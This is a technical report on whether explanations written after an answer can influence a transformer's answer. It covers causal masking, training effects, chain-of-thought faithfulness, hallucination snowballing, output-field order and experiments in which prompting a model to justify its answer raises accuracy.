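# Explanations written after an answer: can they affect what a transformer answers?

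## How a language model writes an answer and an explanation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question first and give reasons afterwards. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) report a typical case in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether 10733 is prime. GPT-4 replied No, and added that 10733 factors into 3 × 3577. Both statements are wrong, because 10733 is prime and 3 × 3577 is 10731. When the researchers asked separately whether 3 divides 10733, GPT-4 correctly said it does not.

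GPT-4 wrote "No" before any digit of "3 × 3577", though a reader would naturally assume that it found the factor first and concluded from it that the number was not prime. It is unclear what the written reasons could have affected, if anything. Perhaps they affected only the text that came after them. Perhaps GPT-4 answers differently when prompted to give reasons, whatever those reasons turn out to be. Or perhaps the many explained answers in its training data shaped how it answers questions. This has some practical importance because people use such explanations to decide whether to trust an answer.

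The answer is the part of the output that commits the model to a choice, which in this example is the word "No". In other tasks it may be an option letter, a number or a tool call (an instruction to run other software). Reasoning text after the answer is a post-answer rationale, and reasoning text before it is pre-answer reasoning. Both terms describe only where the text appears.

### One token at a time

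A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples of such pieces. The model uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A much simpler routine then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Models that write this way are called autoregressive.

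The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the model writes answer-first, the factors fall into two groups:

p(answer, rationale | prompt) = p(answer | prompt) × p(rationale | prompt, answer)

The upright bar means "given". The rationale is missing from the conditions on the answer, while the answer is among the conditions on the rationale. If the model writes reasoning-first, the dependence runs the other way:

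p(reasoning, answer | prompt) = p(reasoning | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, reasoning)

The algebra in these two lines doesn't establish what causes what, because the chain rule of probability can split any joint distribution in either order. The causal order comes from the procedure, in which the program draws the answer from the first factor and only then draws the rationale from the second. One can still infer the answer from the rationale, just as one can infer rain from a wet street. Someone who saw only "3 × 3577" could guess with some confidence that the answer before it was No.

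Accuracy can depend heavily on whether a model writes its answer before or after its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three types of question, with 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 opened with Yes or No 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. Average accuracy was 16.6% for GPT-4 and 39.87% for ChatGPT. Scores could fall well below 50% because the correct answer was the same throughout each set, so a model that leaned towards the wrong word would get most of the set wrong. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rate fell to zero on the senators, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights.

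That comparison changes two things at once, however: the wording of the prompt and the text that stands before the answer. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, keep them apart in their notation. Let x be the question, δ an added instruction, y the answer and c the reasoning. Reasoning-first, the program draws

c from p(c | x, δ), then y from p(y | x, δ, c).

Answer-first, under an instruction to state the answer immediately and then justify it, the program draws

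y from p(y | x, δ), then c from p(c | x, δ, y).

The model conditions its answer on the instruction δ in both orders, but on the reasoning c only when c comes first. As Sin and colleagues point out, one can stop the program as soon as it has written the answer, so that it never writes a justification. Stopping there doesn't change any effect the instruction to justify had on the answer.

### Attention and the causal mask

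The model in this loop is usually a transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Each layer contains an attention step, the only place where one position takes in information from another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

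For the attention step, the layer computes three vectors at each position. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains them intuitively: the query represents the information a position needs, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value is the content it contributes. The match between the query at one position and the key at another gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are never negative and add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. With Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values of the whole text, d for the length of a key and M for the causal mask, the formula is:

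attention output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

Here position i reads from position j. As *Attamba* (2024) notes, the mask changes only the scores for later positions, setting them to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the second of three positions has scores of 1, 2 and 5 for the first, second and third. Without the mask, the third position would receive about 94% of the weight. With the mask, the weights are 27%, 73% and 0%.

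The causal mask matters most in training, when the model processes whole texts in parallel and could otherwise copy the token it has to predict. During generation, there are no later tokens to hide yet. Every layer applies the mask, so information cannot travel from a later position to an earlier one, even indirectly. This is the main step in the proof that later text cannot change an earlier answer.

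Information does travel from earlier positions to later ones. The program stores the keys and values of all past positions in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each stored key and its value can contribute to every later step (*Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, 2026). Tokens sometimes draw on text from much earlier. In *BeaconKV*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of a small reasoning model as it worked through a mathematics problem. Most tokens drew on the text just before them, but tokens 1068 and 1090 drew on positions from about 100 to 450, where the model had set out its plan.

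A model that explains its answer afterward can draw on more than the answer's text. When GPT-4 wrote "3 × 3577", it could attend to the stored activations from the question and from the word "No", including any information in them that it had never written out. An explanation could therefore accurately report how the model reached an answer without having influenced that answer.

The first word of a reply has less computation behind it than later words, because the model must produce it in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Zhang and colleagues argue from complexity theory that one pass cannot determine whether a sufficiently large number is prime, unless some standard conjectures about computation are false. A model that begins its reply to such a question with Yes or No will sometimes be wrong, and it then writes an explanation for whichever answer it gave.

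### What training changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns tokens into activations and activations into probabilities. They stay fixed while the model writes. The training loss measures the model's error, and it is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next in a training text. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

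The training loss for a text is the sum of the errors at all its positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that the error at a late position depends partly on activations from earlier positions, so its gradient also acts on the weights through the computation at those earlier positions. When a training text gives an answer and then explains it, the words of the explanation can therefore change the weights that will produce answers to other questions. The causal mask doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a position from using activations from later positions within a single run, and the changed weights are used in later runs.

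### How to test for a cause

When a language model reasons before it answers, it usually writes a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one of the paper's examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answers 9. Wei and colleagues preferred the term "chain of thought" to "explanation" partly because explanations typically come after the answer.

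An answer that follows reasoning steps may not depend on them. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) intervened on the text by cutting a model's reasoning short and asking for the answer at once, or by putting a mistake into one step and letting the model continue from there. In one problem, the model had correctly taken 24% of 30% and chosen the option 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it chose 4.67%, so in this case the answer did depend on the text. Researchers can also intervene on an instruction, by adding or removing it, or on the model's activations.

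Work on activations relies on two tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, averaged them over the questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other:

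w = average(yes) − average(no)

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Wu and colleagues also caution that a probe may have learned to work out the answer by itself.

Steering tests whether the model uses w. The experimenter adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes and checks whether the answer flips. Since any large enough change to the activations will disrupt a model's output, Cox and colleagues compared the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction perpendicular to w.

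Most such tests are meant to measure whether an explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. GPT-4's factorisation looks like a proof and is quite plausible to anyone who does not multiply it out. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the real basis for it. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation leaves something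 out, so they call for measuring faithfulness by degree.

### Two senses of "post-hoc"

People use "post-hoc" to mean either that an explanation comes after the answer or that it played no part in determining the answer, which causes much confusion. This report uses "post-answer" for the position and "post-hoc" for the causal claim. Lanham and colleagues use "post-hoc" in roughly the causal sense, for reasoning produced once the conclusion is already certain, and they warn that the order of the reasoning and the answer doesn't show which caused the other.

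A post-answer rationale from an autoregressive model is also post-hoc with respect to the answer before it, but a post-hoc rationale need not come after the answer. Cox and colleagues found that in three of their four tasks, a probe could usually predict the final answer well before the model had written any reasoning. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers. Much of that reasoning was therefore post-hoc even though it came before the answer. But on one task, which asked models to spot anachronisms, replacing the original chain of thought with a misleading one changed more than half of the answers in every model. Reasoning may therefore play no part in an ordinary run and still change the answer when someone tampers with it.

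An explanation printed after an answer could influence that answer in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions over several steps, in an order that need not run from left to right. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had one such model, LLaDA, print its answer before its reasoning. The simpler reasoning tokens tended to settle early and the harder answer tokens late, and LLaDA has no causal mask to stop the answer from drawing on text further down the page. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems was about 55% in either order, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, scored only about 23% when it answered first. These results are good, though indirect, evidence that a rationale printed after an answer can help determine it. Altering the rationale midway through generation would be a stricter test.

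Whether reasoning is faithful is a separate question from whether it influences the answer. Lanham and colleagues observe that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning that influences the answer can be unfaithful, although it has fewer ways to be unfaithful.

### Four views

Researchers have defended four views about explanations and answers. One can consistently hold several of them, because each concerns a different cause.

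- Text that follows an answer cannot change it; the supposed cause is the wording of the rationale, within a single left-to-right run.
- A model answers better when told that it must explain; the supposed cause is the instruction, which the model has already processed when it answers.
- Explanations change answers through training; the supposed cause is the training data, which acts by way of the weights.
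- Reasoning written before an answer may not cause it either; the supposed cause is the pre-answer text, which is in a position to influence the answer but need not do so.

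## The view that text after an answer cannot change it

When an autoregressive model writes its answer first, the wording of the rationale cannot have helped to choose the answer, because none of the rationale existed yet. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *SCOTT* when they trained small models to give reasons that match their answers. They had the models write the rationale first, because a rationale generated after the prediction "does not affect the decision making by design".

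The view covers only the wording of the rationale within a single run, and not the instruction to explain or the training data.

### The argument in steps

Suppose the prompt has n tokens and the answer is the single token at position n + 1. Let h(i, l) be the activations at position i after layer l. The first three steps show that h(i, l) depends only on the weights and on tokens 1 to i.

1. Before the first layer, h(i, 0) comes from token i and its position in the text. Nothing later enters into it.
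2. Suppose the claim holds after layer l. In the next layer, attention at position i takes an average over positions 1 to i, because the causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero. Everything in that average comes from h(1, l) to h(i, l), which depend only on tokens 1 to i. The feed-forward network then works on position i alone, so the claim also holds after layer l + 1.
3. Applying step 2 once per layer extends the claim to the last layer, L.
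4. The model computes the answer's probabilities from h(n, L). They therefore depend only on the prompt and the weights.
5. The program draws the answer from those probabilities and appends it. Only then does it draw the rationale, from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the answer.

Replacing the rationale therefore does not change the probability of the answer. This also holds when someone feeds a finished text back through the model to read off the probability of each token, even though the rationale is then part of the input.

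If the answer is several tokens long, the same argument applies to each token, but the first may not determine the whole answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the step at which nine Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 billion to 72 billion weights, start to state their final answer. In 16% to 47% of the outputs that ended in a wrong answer, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 at that step. In about 80% of those cases, the most probable token was a possible beginning of the correct answer, and the model went wrong in later tokens. So the answer can remain undecided until its last token, which still comes before the rationale.

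### Conditioning and intervening

A rationale can be strong evidence about an answer even if it played no part in producing that answer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model answers 1,000 times whether 10733 is prime, and that some of its rationales contain a factorisation.

| Answer | Runs with a factorisation | Runs without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Yes | 10 | 190 | 200 |
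| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The model answers No in 80% of all runs. It answers No in 720 of the 730 runs with a factorisation (about 99%) and in 80 of the other 270 (about 30%). Someone who saw only the rationale would therefore learn a great deal about the answer.

Now suppose an experimenter lets the model answer and then writes a factorisation after every answer, whatever the model would have written. The 200 runs that opened with Yes still open with Yes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(...) for setting something by intervention, as opposed to observing it:

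p(No | factorisation) ≈ 0.99

p(No | do(factorisation)) = p(No | do(no factorisation)) = p(No) = 0.8

Conditioning on a factorisation selects only the runs that contain one, and most of those had already opened with No. Intervening keeps all 1,000 runs and changes only the text after the answer. If the model had reasoned before answering, intervening on the reasoning could have changed the answer too, as it did when Lanham and colleagues altered a percentage in the middle of a chain of thought.

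A correlation between good rationales and correct answers is therefore poor evidence that the rationales helped. We would expect this correlation even if the rationales had no effect, because a model that has just given a wrong answer can hardly write a sound argument for it.

### Rounding errors and drafted text

Two features of real systems look like exceptions. The first is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable token. This shouldn't happen if the prompt and the weights fix the probabilities.

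The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the total. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Such errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, report a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs wrote different words, and their text differed from there on. The researchers tested four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. For one small reasoning model on competition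 mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit formats on identical hardware is enough to change the output.

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines argues that the usual computations in a language model give identical results when repeated on identical inputs, and that servers add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. On this account, a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service, although no information passes from their requests to the user's.

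The rationale plays no role in either explanation, because the chips, the number format and the other requests are all in place when the model computes the answer. The effect might still mislead someone who checks the masking argument by feeding finished texts back through a model. A longer text can change how the chip groups its additions, so the probability of the answer might shift very slightly with the length of the rationale. Comparing rationales of equal length, or repeating the computation at higher precision, could rule this out.

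Speculative decoding looks more like a real exception, because it produces some of the later text before the answer is final. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model then scores them all in parallel. If the draft begins with the answer, it may also contain the first few words of a rationale before the large model accepts or rejects the answer.

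The large model scores each drafted token from the text before it, so a rationale drafted after the answer does not affect the answer's score. Let q(x) be the small model's probability for a token x, and p(x) the large model's. The program keeps x if q(x) ≤ p(x). Otherwise it rejects x with probability 1 − p(x)/q(x). If it rejects x, it discards everything drafted after x and draws a replacement for x with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).

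Suppose the large model gives No a probability of 0.8 and the small one gives it 0.6. In 60% of runs the small model drafts No, which the program always keeps. In the other 40% it drafts Yes, and the program rejects half of these, since 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The replacement is always No, because No is the only word that the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does. The total for No is 60% + 20% = 80%, the same as for the large model alone. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this holds for any drafting model, however poor. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the outputs of language models, also describes the method as preserving the exact output distribution, often at two to three times the speed.

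### Early experiments on order

The masking argument shows that a later rationale has no effect on the answer before it. How much a model loses by answering first is a separate, empirical question, which researchers began to study before transformers became dominant. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

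Their models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. In the answer-first version, a classifier chose the label from the two sentences, and another part of the network then wrote an explanation, starting from that label. Its accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same network without explanations. In the explanation-first version, one network wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.59%, or 81.71% when the first network had an attention mechanism. The second network reached 96.83% when given explanations written by people, so flaws in the generated explanations probably caused the drop.

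Explaining first therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, whereas researchers later found that chains of thought raised it. The explanation-first models did give better explanations. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. Among those that accompanied a correct label, 34.68% were correct in the answer-first model, compared with 49.8% and 64.27% in the two explanation-first models. However, the researchers had also selected the models differently, choosing the answer-first model for the accuracy of its labels and the other two for how well they predicted the words of the explanations.

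Four years later, Wei and colleagues at Google ran a similar comparison on large transformers in their paper on chain-of-thought prompting. They wanted to know whether a chain of thought helps only by helping the model access relevant knowledge, in which case it might help just as much after the answer. Their prompts usually contained eight worked examples. Each example gave only the answer in the standard version, the reasoning before the answer in the chain-of-thought version, and the reasoning after the answer in a third version. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, except in the robot-planning row, which shows results for the larger PaLM.

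| Task | Answer only | Reasoning after answer | Reasoning before answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 29.5 | 30.7 | 36.7 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 40.1 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Dates | 21.5 | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| SayCan (robot planning) | 80.8 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
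| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Tracking coin flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |

Reasoning before the answer beat both alternatives on every task. When the reasoning came after the answer, scores rose slightly on five tasks and fell on four, and most of the changes were small. Wei and colleagues concluded that the benefit of a chain of thought goes beyond activating knowledge.

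The middle column shows how the rationales in the prompt's examples affected the model's answers. These rationales could influence an answer because they came before it, whereas the mask prevents any rationale written afterward from doing so. They made little difference to these models, except on the last-letter task, where the score dropped to zero. The experiment covered only two models from 2022 and one way of prompting them. Some later studies have found that newer models do answer better when asked for a justification, but that improvement would come from the request, not the justification.

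### Defending a wrong answer

The answer can affect the rationale that follows it, but not the other way around. Zhang and colleagues, whose question about 10733 drew a false factorisation from GPT-4, studied what models write after committing to a wrong answer. GPT-4 and ChatGPT nearly always opened with Yes or No, and they followed every wrong answer with a justification.

The researchers extracted the false claim from each justification and put it to the same model as a separate question in a new session. GPT-4 had written, for instance, that John P. Hale was a senator for New Hampshire whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked whether that was Hale's alma mater, it answered no and named Bowdoin College. In another case, GPT-4 had invented a flight from city K to city G to complete a route. When asked whether the list contained such a flight, it correctly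 answered that there was none.

On average, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false claims in this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67.37%. GPT-4 rejected 94.3% of its false claims about flights but 74.3% of those about senators, and ChatGPT rejected only 36.9% of its false factorisations. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes that it would not otherwise have made. They suggest that it happens because training teaches models to continue a text consistently. After the word "No", a factorisation is a natural continuation.

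Drawing tokens more randomly barely helped. At the most random setting tested, GPT-4's average error rate fell by less than two percentage points. Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors, but snowballing persisted in the rest. When asked separately, GPT-4 rejected claims from an average of 94.90% of its remaining wrong answers. In one chain of thought, ChatGPT listed three onward flights from a city that had only two, then used the nonexistent flight in its next step. A false step early in the reasoning can evidently lead to further false claims, just as a false answer can.

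These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 said "No" because it had found a factor of 3, since it denied the factor when asked separately. They are weaker evidence that the word "No" caused the false factorisation. The separate question was simpler than the original, came in a new session, and named a single claim to check, and any of these differences could have made the model more accurate. A more direct test would replace "No" with "Yes" at the start of the reply and see whether the factorisation disappears.

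In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for the same pattern in newer models, using long factual answers instead of replies to yes/no questions. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, a false claim made the next claim more likely to be false than a true claim did, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. The larger models made fewer false claims to begin with. After a true claim, the chance that the next would be false was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the largest.

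The increase remained when Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims, which makes it less likely that the increase only reflects false claims clustering on difficult topics. In an intervention, a stronger model scored the candidates for each next token, and the program made a token less likely if the two models' disagreement about it was unusually large or small. Doing this only between a false claim and the claim after it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This shows that what a model writes just after an error affects whether it makes another. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the first error, because the intervention also added information from a stronger model.

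### Answer fields and scores

Software that uses a language model often needs the output in a fixed format such as JSON, with labelled fields. A developer might ask for a "reason" field and an "answer" field. The order of the fields makes a difference to the model, because it writes them one after the other, but usually not to the program that reads the result.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how format restrictions affect accuracy. One task was to join the last letters of several words, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in ordinary text and 1.78% in JSON mode, a setting that forces the output to be valid JSON. In every JSON-mode reply, the answer field came before the reason field. The prompts had asked for step-by-step thinking, but the model wrote its reasons after the answer, too late to improve it.

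On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.6% in ordinary text and 29.87% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues attribute the drops on reasoning tasks to the order of the fields, although JSON mode also restricts which tokens the model may write. Their results for a newer model, GPT-4o mini, suggest that the format itself need not lower scores much. GPT-4o mini scored 86.07% on the last-letter task with a setting that guarantees output matching the developer's schema, compared with 83.11% in ordinary text and 76.00% in JSON mode.

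Tasks that need less reasoning showed a different pattern. On a medical diagnosis task with 49 possible diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in ordinary text and 84.92% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suspect that the format helped by limiting the possible answers. A developer may lose little by putting the answer first in such classification tasks, as long as nobody mistakes the reason field for the basis of the decision.

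It is easy to make the same mistake when a language model grades essays or the output of other models. If the form asks for a score and then a comment, the model settles the score before it writes the comment. Suppose the model gives an essay 9 out of 10 and then writes that the essay's central calculation is wrong. The model may or may not have registered the error when it chose the score, but it wrote the criticism too late to lower the 9. Praise in the comment is also hard to interpret, because the snowballing results suggest that a model may defend a score it has already given, even with claims it would otherwise reject. If the form asks for the comment first, what the model writes about the essay can at least affect the score.

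## The view that a model answers better when told it must explain

A grading form that asks for a score and then a comment may still yield better scores than one that asks for a score alone, because the model reads the request for a comment before it writes the score. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared such forms. They had ChatGPT grade news summaries and conversational replies on eight qualities, such as coherence, and checked its ratings against people's. Their main measure was Pearson's r, which is 1 if two sets of ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

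For the coherence of summaries, r was 0.344 when the prompt ended in "score only" and 0.557 when it asked for a rating and then an explanation. All eight correlations rose, but the gains varied a lot. For how engaging a reply was, r rose only from 0.557 to 0.567. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation steers ChatGPT towards ratings that are easy to explain, and that these tend to be the ratings people would give. This is a guess that their experiment did not test.

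### Four extra words

Sin and colleagues tried the same thing in 2026 on questions with definite answers. They compared two prompts, each containing an instruction for the task, three examples and the question. The direct prompt ended with "State the final answer immediately." The post-reasoning prompt ended with "State the final answer immediately and justify your answer." Some of the models can reason at length before they reply, but they switched this off for the main experiments. They also set the models to always pick the most probable token.

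They tested 13 models, ten with public weights and three commercial, on nine benchmarks, for a total of 117 settings. Five of the benchmarks contain problems from the AMC and HMMT mathematics contests, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, GPQA with questions in graduate-level science and MMLU-Pro with up to ten options per question. BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of reasoning tasks. Asking for a justification raised accuracy in 99 of the 117 settings (84.62%). The mean relative gain was 15.57%, and the mean absolute gain was about 2.1 percentage points.

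The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, first with the direct prompt and then with the request to justify.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.20 → 43.60 | 54.73 → 59.90 | 60.87 → 70.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.21 → 57.08 | 72.07 → 76.13 | 73.46 → 73.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.82 → 44.72 | 54.47 → 53.30 | 60.56 → 62.88 |
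| Mistral-Small (24B) | 37.75 → 40.22 | 53.33 → 54.43 | 59.88 → 60.80 |
| Qwen3.5 (4B) | 37.53 → 42.92 | 43.87 → 45.57 | 52.00 → 54.42 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 43.60 → 58.65 | 50.60 → 51.17 | 56.07 → 57.52 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 49.89 → 62.70 | 66.00 → 65.87 | 69.91 → 68.67 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on all nine benchmarks, by 3.8 points on average. GPT-5.4 Mini improved on seven, but its average gain was only 0.7 points. The largest Qwen3.5 model gained almost 13 points on GPQA and scored slightly lower on the other two benchmarks in the table.

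### The instruction and the explanation

These gains are compatible with the masking argument. In the notation of Sin and colleagues, x is the question, y the answer and c the justification. Write δ₀ for the direct instruction and δ₁ for the instruction that adds "and justify your answer". To get the probability of an answer regardless of which justification follows it, add up over all possible justifications:

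Σ p(y | x, δ₁) × p(c | x, δ₁, y) = p(y | x, δ₁)

The first factor does not depend on c, so it comes out of the sum, and the probabilities of the justifications add up to one. The right-hand side is also the probability of y when the program stops right after the answer.

One can now separate two effects that the phrase "explaining improves the answer" runs together:

effect of the instruction = p(y | x, δ₁) − p(y | x, δ₀)

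effect of the explanation = p(y | x, δ₁, do(c)) − p(y | x, δ₁, do(c′)) = 0

Here c and c′ are any two justifications placed after the answer. The masking argument shows that the second effect is zero in an autoregressive model, but only an experiment can measure the first. The gain comes entirely from the four extra words in the prompt, so a developer can keep those words and discard every justification without losing any of it. Adding justifications to answers from the direct prompt, however good they are, does not improve those answers.

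Sin and colleagues recommend the first of these for practical use. In their timing tests, they stopped the program once the answer was complete. Llama-3.3 (70B) then took 0.15 to 0.24 seconds to answer a typical question, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.07 to 0.17 seconds under the direct prompt.

### Asking for something else

The request to justify might help only because it makes the prompt longer or tells the model to write more after the answer. Sin and colleagues tested this by running three of the models, Llama-3.1 (8B), Gemma-3 (12B) and Mistral-Small (24B), with two other requests. One asked for the answer and then "a concise summary", and the other asked the model to "report your confidence with a brief explanation". The examples and settings were the same for all three requests. For comparison, the first row below gives the average for the same three models with the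 direct prompt in the main experiments.

| Request after the answer | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.71 | 41.61 | 20.77 | 32.03 |
| Summary | 32.59 | 43.54 | 20.24 | 32.12 |
| Confidence and brief explanation | 34.53 | 44.40 | 21.05 | 33.33 |
| Justification | 35.88 | 45.26 | 21.76 | 34.30 |

Compared with the direct prompt (first row), asking for a justification raised scores by 2.17 points on GPQA, 3.65 on MMLU-Pro and 0.99 on GSM8K. On GPQA, asking for a justification scored 3.29 points higher than asking for a summary, but the comparison with the direct prompt shows that about a third of this difference arose because the summary request lowered the score.

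How much of the gain comes from asking for a justification in particular depends on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, asking for a summary produced 1.93 of the 3.65 points, so about half of the gain there can be accounted for without the request to explain. On GPQA and GSM8K, asking for a summary lowered accuracy, and the gain appeared only when the prompt asked for some kind of reason. Averaged over the three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 0.1 points when the prompt asked for a summary, 1.3 for a confidence statement and 2.3 for a justification.

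The confidence prompt is an awkward control because it also asks for an explanation. The remaining difference of about one point between it and the justification prompt might reflect what the model has to explain, how fully it has to explain it, or just the wording. Asking for confidence as only a percentage would have been more informative.

Sin and colleagues conclude that the need to justify an answer shapes the computation that produces it. They attribute this to pre-caching, in which a transformer computes something at one position because it will help with later tokens. The comparison of prompts fits that account but cannot establish it, because it measured accuracy and not the models' internal computation. It also left out the Qwen3.5 models, which had the most striking gains on GPQA.

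### Checking the gains

A mean relative gain of 15.57% sounds much larger than 2.1 percentage points because relative gains are largest where scores are lowest. The absolute figure is a better guide to what a user would notice. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 13.22% to 16.83% on the February HMMT problems, a relative gain of 27%. On MMLU-Pro it gained more in absolute terms, 5.17 points, but the relative gain was only 9% because it started from 54.73%. Some of the smaller models solve almost none of the contest problems. Even with the request to justify, Llama-3.1 (8B) scored 2.18% on the November HMMT problems, or 8 out of 367. At that level, going from seven correct answers to eight is a relative gain of 14%.

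Counting settings has a similar weakness, because a tiny gain counts as much as a large one. GPT-5.4 Mini's score on the November HMMT problems rose from 7.90% to 8.17%, a gain of one problem, and on GPQA it answered four more of the 445 questions correctly.

The largest gains, however, come from very few models. The two larger Qwen3.5 models gained 15.05 and 12.81 points on GPQA, and these two settings contribute about 11% of all the points gained across the 117 settings. The 9-billion-weight model improved by 15 points on GPQA but by only 0.57 on MMLU-Pro, which is odd because both tests use multiple-choice questions. Perhaps the direct prompt brings out some habit in these models on GPQA, such as favouring one option letter, and the longer prompt suppresses it. Comparing how often the models choose each letter under the two prompts would be an easy way to check.

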